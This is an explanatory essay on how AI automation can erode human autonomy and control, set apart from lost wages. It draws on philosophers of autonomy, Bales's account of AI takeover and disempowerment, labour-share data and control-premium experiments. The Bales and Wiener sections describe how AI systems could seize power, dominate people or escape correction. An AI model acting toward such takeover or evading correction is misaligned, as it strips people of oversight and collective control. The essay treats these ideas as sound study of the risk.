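# Human autonomy and control as values at stake in AI automation

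## What autonomy and control mean

Automation means having machines do tasks, including mental tasks, that people did before. Its best-known harms are lost jobs and lower wages. It can also take away people's say over how they work, how they live and where their society is heading, even if everyone's income stays the same. Philosophers describe this loss in terms of autonomy, which is roughly self-government, and in terms of power.

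Suppose a claims assessor at an insurance company has spent fifteen years reading files, phoning claimants when something looked odd, deciding whether to pay and how much, and choosing the order of her cases. Then the company installs an AI system that ranks the files, settles each claim and drafts the letter. She keeps her title and salary, but her work is now to open each file and press a button to confirm the result, with no option to change or reject it. The main accounts of autonomy disagree about whether she has lost any.

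### Endorsing one's own motives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) treats individual autonomy as the capacity to live by one's own motives rather than motives someone else has instilled. Autonomy differs from freedom, which concerns whether people can act on their motives. A person can also lack autonomy in one part of life and still be autonomous overall, like a smoker who cannot quit but otherwise runs her own affairs.

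Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory of free will, which later writers adopted as a theory of autonomy, explains what makes a motive someone's own. It starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. In Frankfurt's example, reproduced in teaching notes from Pomona College, an unwilling addict takes the drug but can still meaningfully deny that the force moving him is his own, because he wants to be moved by a different desire. On this view, people act freely when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. Frankfurt also required that they endorse that desire wholeheartedly.

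The software has left the assessor's desires unchanged but removed the occasions for acting on some of them. If she is glad to be rid of the decisions and has no wish to feel otherwise, she passes Frankfurt's test. She may pass it even if she hates the new work, since she may be doing it to pay her daughter's university fees and fully endorse that motive. She fails only if she has come to act on a motive she disowns. This could happen if she wants to act out of fairness to claimants but notices, at the two-hundredth file of the day, that she cares only about reaching the end of the queue.

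Gerald Dworkin's *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) also ties autonomy to reflecting on one's motives and identifying with them, but adds that the process of identification must meet certain standards. So the assessor's contentment does not count if it rests on accuracy figures that the company doctored.

A harder case involves no deceit. A few months after losing her discretion, the assessor decides that she never much wanted it. The social theorist Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation and illustrated it with the fox who cannot reach the grapes and concludes that he doesn't want them. John Christman's version of the endorsement theory tests such cases by asking whether she would feel alienated from her new preference if she looked back at how it formed. The question is reasonable, but it isn't obvious that she could answer it. Daniele Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy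 In An Age Of AI* describes an experiment at Lund University in which people picked the most attractive of several faces and the experimenters then handed them a face they had not picked. Most failed to notice and went on to explain a choice they had never made. An assessor who signs letters giving reasons for decisions that software reached may be in much the same position.

Critics have made this point more generally. If pressure can shape a person's desires, it can also shape her judgements about them, and checking those judgements against still higher ones starts a regress. Defenders of the theory usually add conditions, for example that the reflection be free of distortion or have the right kind of history. These conditions deal with the doctored figures but help less with the slow change of heart, where it is hard to say which influence counts as distorting.

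### Having options

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy depends largely on conditions outside a person's mind. An autonomous person is part author of their own life, which requires a working mind, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Two of his cases illustrate an inadequate range of options. A man who has fallen into a pit has only trivial choices. A woman alone on an island is hunted by a wild animal, and every choice she makes is about survival. Neither can shape their own life, even though no other person is interfering with them and their desires may be entirely their own.

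At work, the assessor is close to the position of Raz's man in the pit, who has only trivial choices, such as when to eat. But Raz was asking about whole lives, and she still has her evenings, her friends, her vote and her right to resign. Resigning is a real option if other insurers still pay for human judgement, but if they have all bought similar systems, she would only move to another job pressing a button.

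Raz never specified how many options are enough, but he suggested that people need options that let them use the capacities humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining things and occupying the mind. The assessor easily passes this test if she sings in a choir and plays chess at weekends. Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, thinks the test is too generic. In his example, which is close to her situation, a man has organised his life around a family farm, and the market drives family farms out of business. He can still take up other occupations, but he has lost a vital option, Wall's term for one that a person must keep to continue the life they have already chosen. The longer someone has been committed to a project, the harder it is to swap it for another. The same software may therefore take much more from an assessor who has done the job for fifteen years than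 from a colleague who joined last spring.

Wall thinks that a society which lets the farm close should admit that it is putting the economic interests of the community ahead of the autonomy of some of its members. He does not conclude that the farmer has a right to his farm, since keeping it open might cost other people too much.

He also describes a person who always gets what they would have chosen but has no control over it. Suppose the insurer's system settles every claim exactly as the assessor would have. She approves of each result and wants nothing different, so Frankfurt's test shows no loss. Wall still thinks she lacks something, because living on one's own terms depends partly on what would have happened if one had decided differently. If she changed her mind about a claim, the outcome would stay the same.

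### Relations with other people

Feminist philosophers were at first suspicious of autonomy because the ideal seemed to describe a self-sufficient man. Many of them have since rebuilt it as relational autonomy, the view that a person's relationships and social position help to make her autonomous or prevent it. One of their test cases, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She wears what her husband likes, moves to whatever city suits his career and counts her own interests as less important than his, all without inner conflict. Andrea Westlund pointed out that such a woman seems to pass Frankfurt's test. Marina Oshana argues that the wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, regardless of how she feels about it. For Oshana, autonomy requires actual power over the matters central to one's life.

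Critics find that answer disrespectful because it overrules a competent adult's view of her own life, and they worry that it invites others to interfere for her own good. The same dispute would arise over a contented assessor. If her work is central to her life, Oshana's reasoning implies a real loss despite her contentment. Her contentment, if authentic, settles the question on the endorsement theories but not on Raz's or Oshana's.

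Catriona Mackenzie has tried to end the stand-off by treating autonomy as having several dimensions, which the rival theories had each mistaken for the whole. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view, they are:

- **Self-determination**, having the outside opportunities to make and carry out decisions that matter in one's life. At work the assessor has lost nearly all of these.
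- **Self-governance**, having the skills and capacities to make such decisions. Hers are intact on the day the software arrives, and may not stay so if she never uses them.
- **Self-authorisation**, regarding oneself as entitled to decide and to answer for what one does. When a claimant rings to ask why the company refused to pay, she can only read out the letter. If that goes on for long enough she may stop thinking of the decisions as something she could have a view on.

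This describes her case more usefully than a single yes or no. It leaves open whether a person needs all the dimensions to count as autonomous, and how to weigh a loss on one against a gain on another.

None of these accounts requires people to be free of outside influence. Cavalli quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called that idea "a philosophical fantasy". Cavalli argues that autonomy is a process that a person's surroundings can support or weaken. A machine can affect someone's choices without reducing their autonomy, as a good teacher does. Whether it reduces their autonomy depends on how it affects their options, their abilities and their standing to decide.

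### The job, the life and the society

Automation can take away people's say at three levels. Job discretion is the extent to which workers decide the method, order and pace of their own work. Personal autonomy is people's say over their lives as a whole, including where to live, whom to live with and what to spend their years on. Collective control is people's ability to steer their society together, and correct its course, through votes, markets and institutions. Philosophers now apply "autonomy" mainly to individuals, but the word first described Greek cities that made their own laws.

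A person can have autonomy or control at one level and lack it at another. The assessor has lost her discretion at work but kept most of her autonomy in the rest of her life. A surgeon under a dictatorship may have great discretion in the operating theatre but no political voice. The levels can also conflict. When an electorate votes to replace officials' judgement with fixed rules, it exercises collective control but reduces the officials' discretion. Wall sees a similar tension in protecting vital options, because a society that keeps every existing way of life going will stifle new ones that other people want. An argument from workers losing discretion to humanity losing control therefore needs several intermediate steps.

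At each level it also matters whether people choose once or keep choosing. John Stuart Mill discussed women who freely entered polygamous marriages that then left them very little freedom. On one conception, these women live autonomously because they chose that life. Wall prefers a conception on which autonomy means continuing to make one's own decisions, so they do not. He allows for binding commitments, such as an ordinary marriage, if enough options remain afterwards. The assessor might have voted for the new system in a staff ballot, and a whole country might one day vote to hand its decisions to machines. On Wall's view, neither vote would make what followed autonomous.

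### Power, and three ways of losing it

The language of power suits the larger levels better. "Power over" someone is, roughly, the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to do a wide range of things. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales uses this distinction to ask what people would lose if AI systems became very powerful.

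Bales argues that humans need not lose power when AI systems gain it, although people often infer that they must. Illegitimate power over someone always has a loser, but power to do things need not. A researcher who cures cancer becomes able to do much more, and so do the patients. The reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power concern power to do things, so they don't by themselves show that humans will lose power. An argument for that conclusion has to explain how the loss would happen. For example, the systems might use up resources that people need, or their abilities might give someone power over others.

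Having power over people does not always disempower them. A basketball coach decides who trains and who plays, but does so with the team's consent and for its good. Bales therefore distinguishes three losses that do count as disempowerment.

Domination is being subject to another's illegitimate power. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, though one likely sign is that its holder can ignore the interests of the people under it. A person can be dominated even if the holder never uses the power, and Robert Sparrow has argued that people should want to avoid machines having such power, even unused. For example, if a ride-hailing company's software can close a driver's account without a reason and no human hears appeals, a driver who has worked four years without trouble is still dominated, because he can work only as long as the software doesn't close his account.

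Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a flourishing life of one's own, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding things worth doing. If a town's employers automated almost all of their work and residents had no other income, many of them would be incapacitated in this way, even if nobody was giving them orders.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A dictator who used AI to rule the world would dominate billions of people, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because a human would still be deciding. Humanity would be disenfranchised if AI systems drafted the laws, set the budgets and directed the investment, and the ministers who signed the papers had no practical way to do anything else. People in such a world might still live comfortably, so humanity could be disenfranchised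 without being incapacitated.

Bales was writing about AI takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, and he concluded that the most radical losses would require extremely powerful systems. He mentioned but set aside slower routes, such as AI spreading into so many settings that people can no longer understand or shape what happens. But his three terms describe the position people end up in, regardless of how they got there, so they also fit a gradual loss. He did not count it as disenfranchisement when AI systems shape what people believe and want but people still make the decisions. Dworkin's standards for endorsement address a similar case, in which the assessor is one person rather than a whole society.

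### An older worry

The fear that machines will escape human control is much older than current AI. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler wrote of machines taking control of mankind, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people were wrong to laugh at him. Wiener had seen checkers programs that adjusted their strategy from past games and could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. He worried mainly that people might be able to correct a machine in principle but not know when to switch it off, because they would understand what it was doing only after it had done it. He compared this to ataxia, an illness in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable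 bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener also argued that people want such machines to be both intelligent and obedient, as slave owners wanted their slaves to be, but that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience.

Other writers worried less about machines outrunning their makers than about people adjusting themselves to machines. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954 in French, 1964 in English) that the search for the most efficient method in every field had become self-perpetuating. Once a more efficient method exists, people feel bound to adopt it, and all they can do is record which method won. The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up the theme in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), describing what he called reverse adaptation, in which people change their goals to fit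 the tools they have. For example, an insurer might buy software to settle fair claims faster, and some years later regard a fair claim as one that the software scores highly.

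## Why losing control differs from losing wages

The claims assessor's salary stays fixed in the story so that whatever she loses can't be money. Wages can also fall without any loss of control. Suppose the insurer never buys the software but has a bad year and cuts every salary by a third. The assessor may have to sell her car, and she may well be angrier than she would have been about the button, but she still reads the files, phones claimants and decides whether to pay.

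| | She keeps her say over claims | She loses her say over claims |
|---|---|---|
| Her pay stays the same | The job as it was before the software | She confirms the system's decisions on her old salary |
| Her pay falls | She decides every claim for two-thirds of her old salary | She confirms the system's decisions for a small fee per file |

All four jobs could exist, so losing control and losing pay are different losses. A loss of control can be completely absent from wage statistics. A labour economist with only payroll data could not tell the two jobs in the top row apart. This doesn't show that one loss usually happens without the other, which of them is worse, or that money can't make up for lost control.

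### How pay can rise while work matters less

Something similar can happen to a whole economy. The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for their work. Average pay equals the labour share times output, divided by the number of workers:

average pay = labour share × output ÷ workers

This is an accounting identity, so it assumes nothing about how people or firms behave. Pay can rise while labor's share of output falls, as long as output per worker grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks.

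If 100 workers produce an output of 100 and receive 60% of it, the wage bill is 60, or 0.6 each. If automation then raises output to 1,000 and the labour share drops to 9%, the wage bill for the same workers is 90, or 0.9 each, so their pay rises by half. Their pay would rise at any labour share above 6%. Meanwhile, the machine owners' income rises from 40 to 910.

Suppose the workers withhold some of their work. If employers pay labour its marginal product, meaning the output that a little extra work adds, then withdrawing 1% of all work reduces output by an amount equal to 1% of the wage bill. That is 0.6 out of 100 (0.6% of output) before automation and 0.9 out of 1,000 (0.09%) afterwards. The absolute loss is larger after automation because an hour of work produces more, but everyone else has so much more to live on that they would barely notice it.

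The calculation holds only for small withdrawals of labour. The effect of a large strike depends on how easily machines can replace the strikers. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a textbook description of production in which the labour share stays constant however much people work, a walkout by half the workforce would cut output by 34% before automation and by 6% after it. A total walkout would stop production in both cases, because production in this model always requires some human work. If machines can instead replace people at a fixed rate in every task, a total walkout in the automated economy would cut output by only 9%.

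Labour's share of national income is only a rough guide to bargaining power, the ability to win concessions by withholding something others need. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny part of national income, but they can ground every plane in a country by striking. The share is a better guide when machines can easily do the strikers' work, which is the situation people fear from AI. A low share may also change how much governments need their citizens, but that also depends on politics.

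### Evidence that a falling share can raise wages

The example is extreme, but economists have found a milder version of it in real data. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a declining labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. By their figures, the US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019.

Their model assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling both capital and labour doubles output). Automation pushes wages down by reducing the labour share, the fraction of output that goes to workers, but it can also push them up by raising output per worker. They prove that the labour share at which wages peak depends only on the amount of capital per unit of labour. If the actual share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises wages.

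Autor and Kausik then fitted a standard production function to data from the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, and concluded that the labour share was above the peak in all twelve. For the US, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share (1% of its own level) raises average wages by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share, and most of the rest to better technology and more capital. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they think held back wage growth by about 6%.

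The bookkeeping is sound, but the estimates are less reliable. The formula behind the 2.4% includes the logarithm of capital per hour of work. Judging by the result, Autor and Kausik measured that capital in single dollars. If they had used thousands of dollars, the logarithm would be negative for the US, and a falling share would appear to lower wages. The choice of units has no economic meaning, so it is hard to put much weight on the 2.4%.

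They also point out that their result depends on competition. They would expect wages to fall if workers' share of income is falling because powerful firms keep more of it. Average wages can also rise while pay drops in particular industries, so an insurance assessor could still earn less.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) presents a theoretical model with a compatible result for AI. In the model, AI raises wages unless it can replace labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. It is unclear whether those estimates will hold for AI agents, which can take on long tasks that once needed a skilled person.

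### The US labour share in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the US labour share at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the preceding year, hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Workers therefore earned slightly more per hour while their share of output fell, as in the example but on a far smaller scale.

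Other sources give different numbers because they define labour's share differently. The bureau divides what non-farm businesses pay for labour by the value of what they produce. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a Commerce Department figure for the same quarter that divides workers' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy. On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income.

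Comparing Autor and Kausik's 67.8% for 1987 with the bureau's 52.7% would mix two measures and exaggerate the fall since then. Their figure is higher than any quarter in the bureau's series, which peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

The record low is also weak evidence about AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that the share held between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001. That was two decades before chatbots. Besides technology, economists have blamed globalisation, the growth of dominant firms, weaker unions and an ageing population. If weaker unions explain much of the fall, workers lost bargaining power before their share of income fell. The labour share also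 doesn't measure how much say people have in their jobs, since the assessor's salary counts the same whether she decides claims or presses a button.

### Whether money can make up for lost control

Money can compensate for a loss of control in the sense economists usually give the word, though people sometimes say that no amount could. Economists count someone as compensated if a payment leaves her no worse off by her own judgement. For a large enough raise, the assessor would probably take the button and be glad of it. People often accept jobs that give them less control in return for better pay, and researchers have measured how much money people will give up to keep a choice.

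But that test needs her agreement. If the company installs the system and then gives everyone a 5% raise, the raise reflects the company's guess about what her discretion was worth to her, and she never had the chance to refuse the trade. Her answer may also depend on when someone asks. After a year at the button, she might have stopped wanting the discretion she can't have, and name a much lower price than she would have on the first day.

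Compensation can also mean replacing what someone lost, as when insurance money buys a new bicycle after a theft. The assessor can't replace her say over claims this way. At best, she could take a pay cut to work for an insurer that still leaves decisions to people, and once no such insurers are left, no amount of money will help.

People can also lose collective control through choices that are reasonable for each of them. Suppose a company offers every citizen $1,000 for their vote. One vote almost never decides an election, so each person gives up very little by selling and might reasonably accept. But if most people sell, the company gains control of the government for far less than the citizens would have demanded had they bargained together.

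### A life without work

Some philosophers see the end of paid work as a gain in autonomy, because many adults have the least say over their time when they are at work. John Danaher, who wrote *Automation and Utopia* (2019), calls paid employment "structurally bad", partly because of its hierarchies and the limited autonomy it allows. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) sets out this case before replying to it. Danaher holds that people can excel, contribute, belong and earn respect just as well outside paid work, and that they do so less often only because their jobs take up the time. The economist Daniel Susskind calls work "the new opium" and thinks that people find meaning in it mainly because they spend most of their lives there. They might find meaning elsewhere if society were not organised around work.

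For the assessor, this would mean keeping her salary without going to work. She would gain forty hours a week and no longer answer to a manager. She might well be better off on Raz's account of autonomy, which concerns the range of options in a whole life. But this argument supports abolishing her job, not keeping her at her desk with nothing to decide. The button job takes up her time and gives her no say, which is what Danaher dislikes about work. By his standards, automating people's decisions while keeping them at work could therefore leave them worse off than either the old job or no job.

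Scripter grants that the link between work and meaning depends on the society, but denies that this helps people who have already built their lives around a job. Suppose self-driving lorries replaced long-haul truckers fairly suddenly. A trucker would have plenty of other worthwhile things to do, but if he sees life on the road as who he is, they may not be worthwhile for him, and he can't simply decide to care about them. Such commitments form over years. Some people would manage the change easily, others slowly, and in Scripter's view some never would.

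This resembles Wall's argument about the family farmer, but Scripter is writing about meaning and explicitly sets worker autonomy aside. A person can have either one without the other, like a monk who finds meaning under strict obedience or a consultant who sets her own hours but finds her days empty. Losing a source of meaning is therefore not always a loss of control, but on Wall's view it is one when that source was also a vital option.

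One of the arguments that Scripter builds on bears more directly on control. Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf argue that jobs give people a platform, meaning an organisation with colleagues, equipment and customers, through which they can affect the wider society. Most people have no other such platform. The assessor used to decide whether a family whose kitchen had burned down got the money to rebuild it. Her choir may bring her more joy, but it gives her no comparable influence over other people's lives.

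Scripter limits his argument to a transitional period in which some people have lost their work and society still revolves around it. People born later, who had never expected to have a job, might not miss one. That weakens the argument about identity, since they would have no old commitments to lose. It weakens the argument about platforms less, because people who never had a way to influence society still lack one, even if they may not grieve for it.

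### Why a basic income may not be enough

A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, is the usual proposal for keeping people out of poverty if jobs disappear. Ober and Tasioulas, in *Work, Play, Reality*, doubt that automation would always pay for one, because a good deal of it displaces workers with little gain in productivity. Their main objection is that even a generous payment would not restore the chance to achieve something difficult and useful, the friendships that come from a shared project, or the self-esteem that lets citizens face one another as equals.

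They also reject the suggestion, which they attribute to Danaher among others, that games could supply the missing achievement. They say that people mostly play games for fun and that the goal of a game, such as getting a ball into a hole, is trivial. A nurse or a plumber achieves something that somebody needed. The point about trivial goals seems right about golf, but it doesn't apply to unpaid work with a serious purpose, such as running a food bank or looking after a parent. Danaher counts voluntary work among the alternatives to a job. So the disagreement is about whether machines would leave such work for people to do, and whether it would feel the same if a machine could do it better.

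The two sides are closer on the faults of existing jobs than they look. Ober and Tasioulas accept that much work has been degrading and that workers' lack of self-direction is a real problem. Danaher would let people leave such work, while Ober and Tasioulas would give them more say in it, including over what AI does there. They mention German co-determination, which gives workers a voice on companies' supervisory boards.

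Santoni de Sio, Almeida and van den Hoven (2024), in *The future of work*, apply a similar idea to society as a whole. They want to go beyond compensating the losers from AI with a basic income, and to govern how the technology develops through inclusive public deliberation. The two approaches differ partly in timing, because a basic income reaches people after somebody else has decided what to automate. Under their proposal, the assessor, the claimants and the public would help decide whether software should settle claims at all.

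They also think that theories of justice should consider more than the distribution of "primary goods", the philosopher John Rawls's term for all-purpose means such as income and rights. They draw on Amartya Sen's idea of capabilities, which are the things a person is actually able to do and be. Two people on the same basic income can have very different capabilities if one lives in a town with a library, a clinic and a bus service and the other doesn't. By this standard, giving both the same income does not fulfil what society owes them.

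None of this is an argument against a basic income. Public deliberation also has a limit. The public might listen carefully to the assessors and still vote for the software because it lowers premiums. The assessors would then lose their say at work, even though they had one as citizens.

### Where the two losses meet

The table at the start separates pay and control more cleanly than is possible in practice, because below some level of income, losing money also means losing control. If the assessor lost a third of her salary, she would still have most of her choices. If the cuts continued until every decision she made was about rent and food, she would be close to the position of Raz's hunted woman on the island. She would have lost much of her autonomy even though nobody had taken any decisions away from her.

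Money also gives people the power to refuse. If the assessor has no savings, she will sign letters she had no part in, but with six months' savings she can refuse, and leave if the company insists. A basic income would give everyone some of that freedom, which is a good reason to want one even if Santoni de Sio and colleagues are right that it isn't enough.

Losing control can also lead to losing wages. The thought experiment holds the assessor's income fixed, but a real employer doesn't have to. The company paid her for fifteen years of judgement, and once it stops using that judgement it has little reason to keep paying for it, because almost anyone can press a button. Her job is therefore likely to move from the top right of the table, where she has full pay but no say, towards the bottom right as her pay falls.

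If people live on payments instead of wages, it matters who can stop the payments. A basic income that an official could cut off at will would leave its recipients dominated in Bales's sense, however comfortable they were. Owning the machines would be more secure. In the worked example, if the 100 workers held equal shares in the capital, each would receive 9.1 a year from it on top of 0.9 in wages, and the fall in the labour share would do them little harm. Autor and Kausik mention Norway, which puts its oil profits into a national fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens, whereas monarchs or a few oligarchs control many other mineral-rich economies. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, so its citizens had a say from the start in how the money was used.

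## How much people value control

People often want to make a decision themselves because they expect a better result. The claims assessor has this reason to keep deciding if she thinks she judges claims better than the software does, but she would lose it if the software became better. On Wall's account, she would still lose something by handing over the decision. To find out whether people care about that loss, researchers have to separate the value of deciding from the value of the outcome. Economists do this through experiments where keeping control costs money. Surveys reach far more people, but most of them measure something slightly different.

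### Putting a price on a decision

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given choice, and a control premium is the money a person gives up to keep that authority. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) measured this premium in a two-part experiment with students in Zurich.

In the first part, a player called the principal starts with the right to run a project and may hand that right to another player, the agent. Whoever then holds the right chooses between two versions of the project, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent. That player also chooses and pays for an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds.

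In one of the ten games, success earns the principal 220 points in her favoured version and 190 in the agent's, and failure earns her 100. An effort of 60 costs her 36 points. If she keeps the right and chooses 60, she has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, which is worth 136 on average. If the agent takes over and chooses an effort of 40, she has no effort cost and has a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100, which is also worth 136 on average.

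The researchers ask the principal for the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over, because a plain choice between keeping and delegating would depend on how hard she expected him to work. The agent has already chosen his effort in secret. If it reaches her minimum, he gets the right to decide, and otherwise she keeps it. Her best strategy is to name the level at which she would be equally happy keeping the decision or delegating it. If she set the minimum higher, she would sometimes keep a decision she would rather have delegated, and if she set it lower, she would sometimes lose one she wanted to keep. A principal who cared only about her average winnings would name 40 in this game, and one who also liked being in charge would name a higher number.

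Her minimum also depends on how she feels about risk and about the agent's winnings, so it can't by itself measure how much she values control. The experiment therefore has a second part, in which the researchers turn her choices into two lotteries. The control lottery has the payoffs and chances she would face if she kept the right, and the delegation lottery has those she would face if the agent only just met her minimum. The researchers ask for the smallest certain sum she would accept in place of each lottery, without telling her where the lotteries came from. A computer then draws a sum at random. She receives it if it is at least as much as she asked for, and otherwise she plays the lottery, so she can't gain by giving a false answer.

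In the game she was indifferent between keeping the right and delegating at her minimum. In the second part nobody has a right to decide anything, so her prices cover only the money. Any gap between them must be what the right was worth to her:

value of control lottery + intrinsic value of the decision right = value of delegation lottery

If she values the control lottery at 100 points and the delegation lottery at 112, the right to decide is worth 12 points to her, or 12% of the control lottery's value.

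The 69 principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher on average. The premium was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%, who apparently preferred not to make the decision themselves. The average payouts of the lotteries differed by only 7.1%. The 16.7% figure also reflects risk, which matters because a principal who keeps the right to decide has to pay for her effort even if the project fails.

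The premium was positive in all ten games, and in points it roughly doubled when the researchers doubled the payoffs. Bartling and colleagues conclude that it could be substantial when the stakes are high. That is a long extrapolation from an experiment in which a successful project earned the principal between about 8 and 34 Swiss francs and the average premium was about 1.60 francs. The results don't show whether a person would give up a sixth of her salary to keep deciding claims.

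### Whether the premium is really about control

The researchers tested several other explanations. The principals most averse to losses in a separate set of gambles did not have larger premiums, which suggests that the premiums did not come from hating to lose something they already held. Nor did most seem to believe that their own involvement brought luck, since 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves.

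A simpler mistake could also look like valuing control. Suppose the principal in the example thinks the agent should work as hard as she would, and demands an effort of 60. Her delegation lottery is then worth 154 on average, 13% more than her control lottery. She may have just forgotten that delegating saves her 36 points of effort, and have no wish to be in charge. The researchers tried to prevent such errors by showing each principal both lotteries side by side and letting her revise her choices. Principals also demanded less effort on average (51) than they chose for themselves (60), so most weren't following that exact rule, but some of the premium may still come from error.

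*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) found a similar result with a much simpler experiment. Participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and were separately asked how likely they thought each was to be right. If participants had cared only about money, those beliefs would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings.

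An earlier version of *The Control Premium* compared participants' bets with those of people who wanted only money and had accurate beliefs. Overconfidence explained some of the extra bets that participants placed on themselves, but 34% could be explained only by a preference for control. This matters for automation because an overconfident assessor might let software decide once she saw its record, while one who simply wants to decide would have as much reason as before to keep the decision.

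### When the delegate is a machine

In the Zurich experiment the agent was a person, so a principal might have wanted to avoid being under someone else's power, or to have power over someone. Neither motive would obviously apply to software. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) separated the motives by repeating the experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent. Some principals faced a person, some faced a computer program with no person involved, and some faced a program that decided on behalf of a person who could only watch.

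If a principal who faces only the program still pays to keep the right, the researchers attribute this to self-reliance, the desire to carry out her own decision. She has no other person's decisions to escape and no one to enjoy power over. Among the 274 principals they analysed, this premium averaged 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan. Self-reliance was the only motive with a significant positive effect in either country. In Japan, principals valued control about twice as highly when they faced the program as when they faced a person.

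So replacing a human boss or colleague with a machine would probably not remove the loss people feel when they stop deciding. But the program was very different from a modern AI agent. It always picked the version of the project that suited its own side and chose its effort at random, and the principals knew this. They might feel differently about giving up a decision to a system that could weigh their interests and explain its choice. The researchers ran extra treatments to check whether people were just avoiding randomness and found no significant sign of it. They also note that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, did find that people wanted independence from others, so it isn't settled which motives lead people to value control.

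In the Zurich study, principals put a higher intrinsic value on the right to decide when their interests and the agent's were closely aligned. Bartling and colleagues suggest that this is because people enjoy a decision less when it hurts someone else. If the pattern holds for machines, a user whose AI system shared her aims perfectly would have one less practical reason to keep control, but she might want to keep it as much as ever.

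We can also use a control premium to predict when people will delegate. Someone with a premium of 17% should hand over a decision once the machine's result is worth over 17% more to her than her own. If it is worth 30% more, she delegates and is better off, but only by about 13%, because she has lost control that she valued. An economist who counted only the better result would overstate her gain. In the assessor's case, the insurer might keep the whole 30% and leave her with only the loss of control.

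People may also accept much less than full control. *Don't patronize me!*, a paper on "preferences for authorship", describes earlier experiments in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could have a small effect on the prediction. An employer who lets the assessor move a settlement up or down by 5% might give her a useful check on the software. But this might also cost the company almost nothing and make her feel in charge of decisions that she barely affects.

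### Deciding in pairs

Groups make many of the decisions that AI could take over. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), also titled *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in Cologne with 210 participants, some of whom acted as principals in pairs that had to agree on every choice. The average premium was 17.0% for people who decided alone, almost exactly the Zurich figure, and 17.6% for pairs.

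But the premium varied widely between pairs. In 21 of them, both members were content with how they had reached their decisions, and the premium was only 8.6%. In the other nine, at least one member had felt excluded or given up at some point, and the premium was 38.7%. Nine pairs is a small sample, and the researchers didn't assign people to argue, so arguing may have made people cling to their decisions or resulted from their tendency to do so.

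The agent in these experiments was always a person, so applying the results to machines is guesswork. If the pattern carried over, a claims department whose members got on well might hand its decisions to software for a modest gain, while a divided one would require much more. The gain required would depend on relations within the department as well as on what it was giving up, which is one reason not to treat the sum of individual control premiums as the value of collective control. Another is that every principal gave up one small decision at a time and kept all her others.

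### What people say they would hand over

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Participants considered nine everyday tasks, such as booking travel or getting support in emotional distress, each from a different area of life. For each task, they imagined that an AI system could do it completely and answered the question "how much of the task would you want it to do?"

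| Answer | Share of 2,601 answers |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

Answers depended heavily on the area. For communication, 25.3% wanted the AI to do everything. For mental health and emotional support, 31.8% wanted it to do nothing. People were divided on personal finance, where 18.7% wanted the AI to do nothing and 17.0% wanted it to do everything.

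Trust had by far the strongest association with how much people wanted the AI to do. One extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with almost half a point more automation. People who worried that automation would make their life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, but an extra point of worry went with a difference of only 0.08. Once the researchers had accounted for the other answers, it made no measurable difference how much a task affected someone's long-term well-being or identity. This fits poorly with Wall's idea of vital options, which suggests that people would guard the tasks they have built their lives around. But few people build their lives around tasks like booking flights, and the survey wasn't designed to find those who do.

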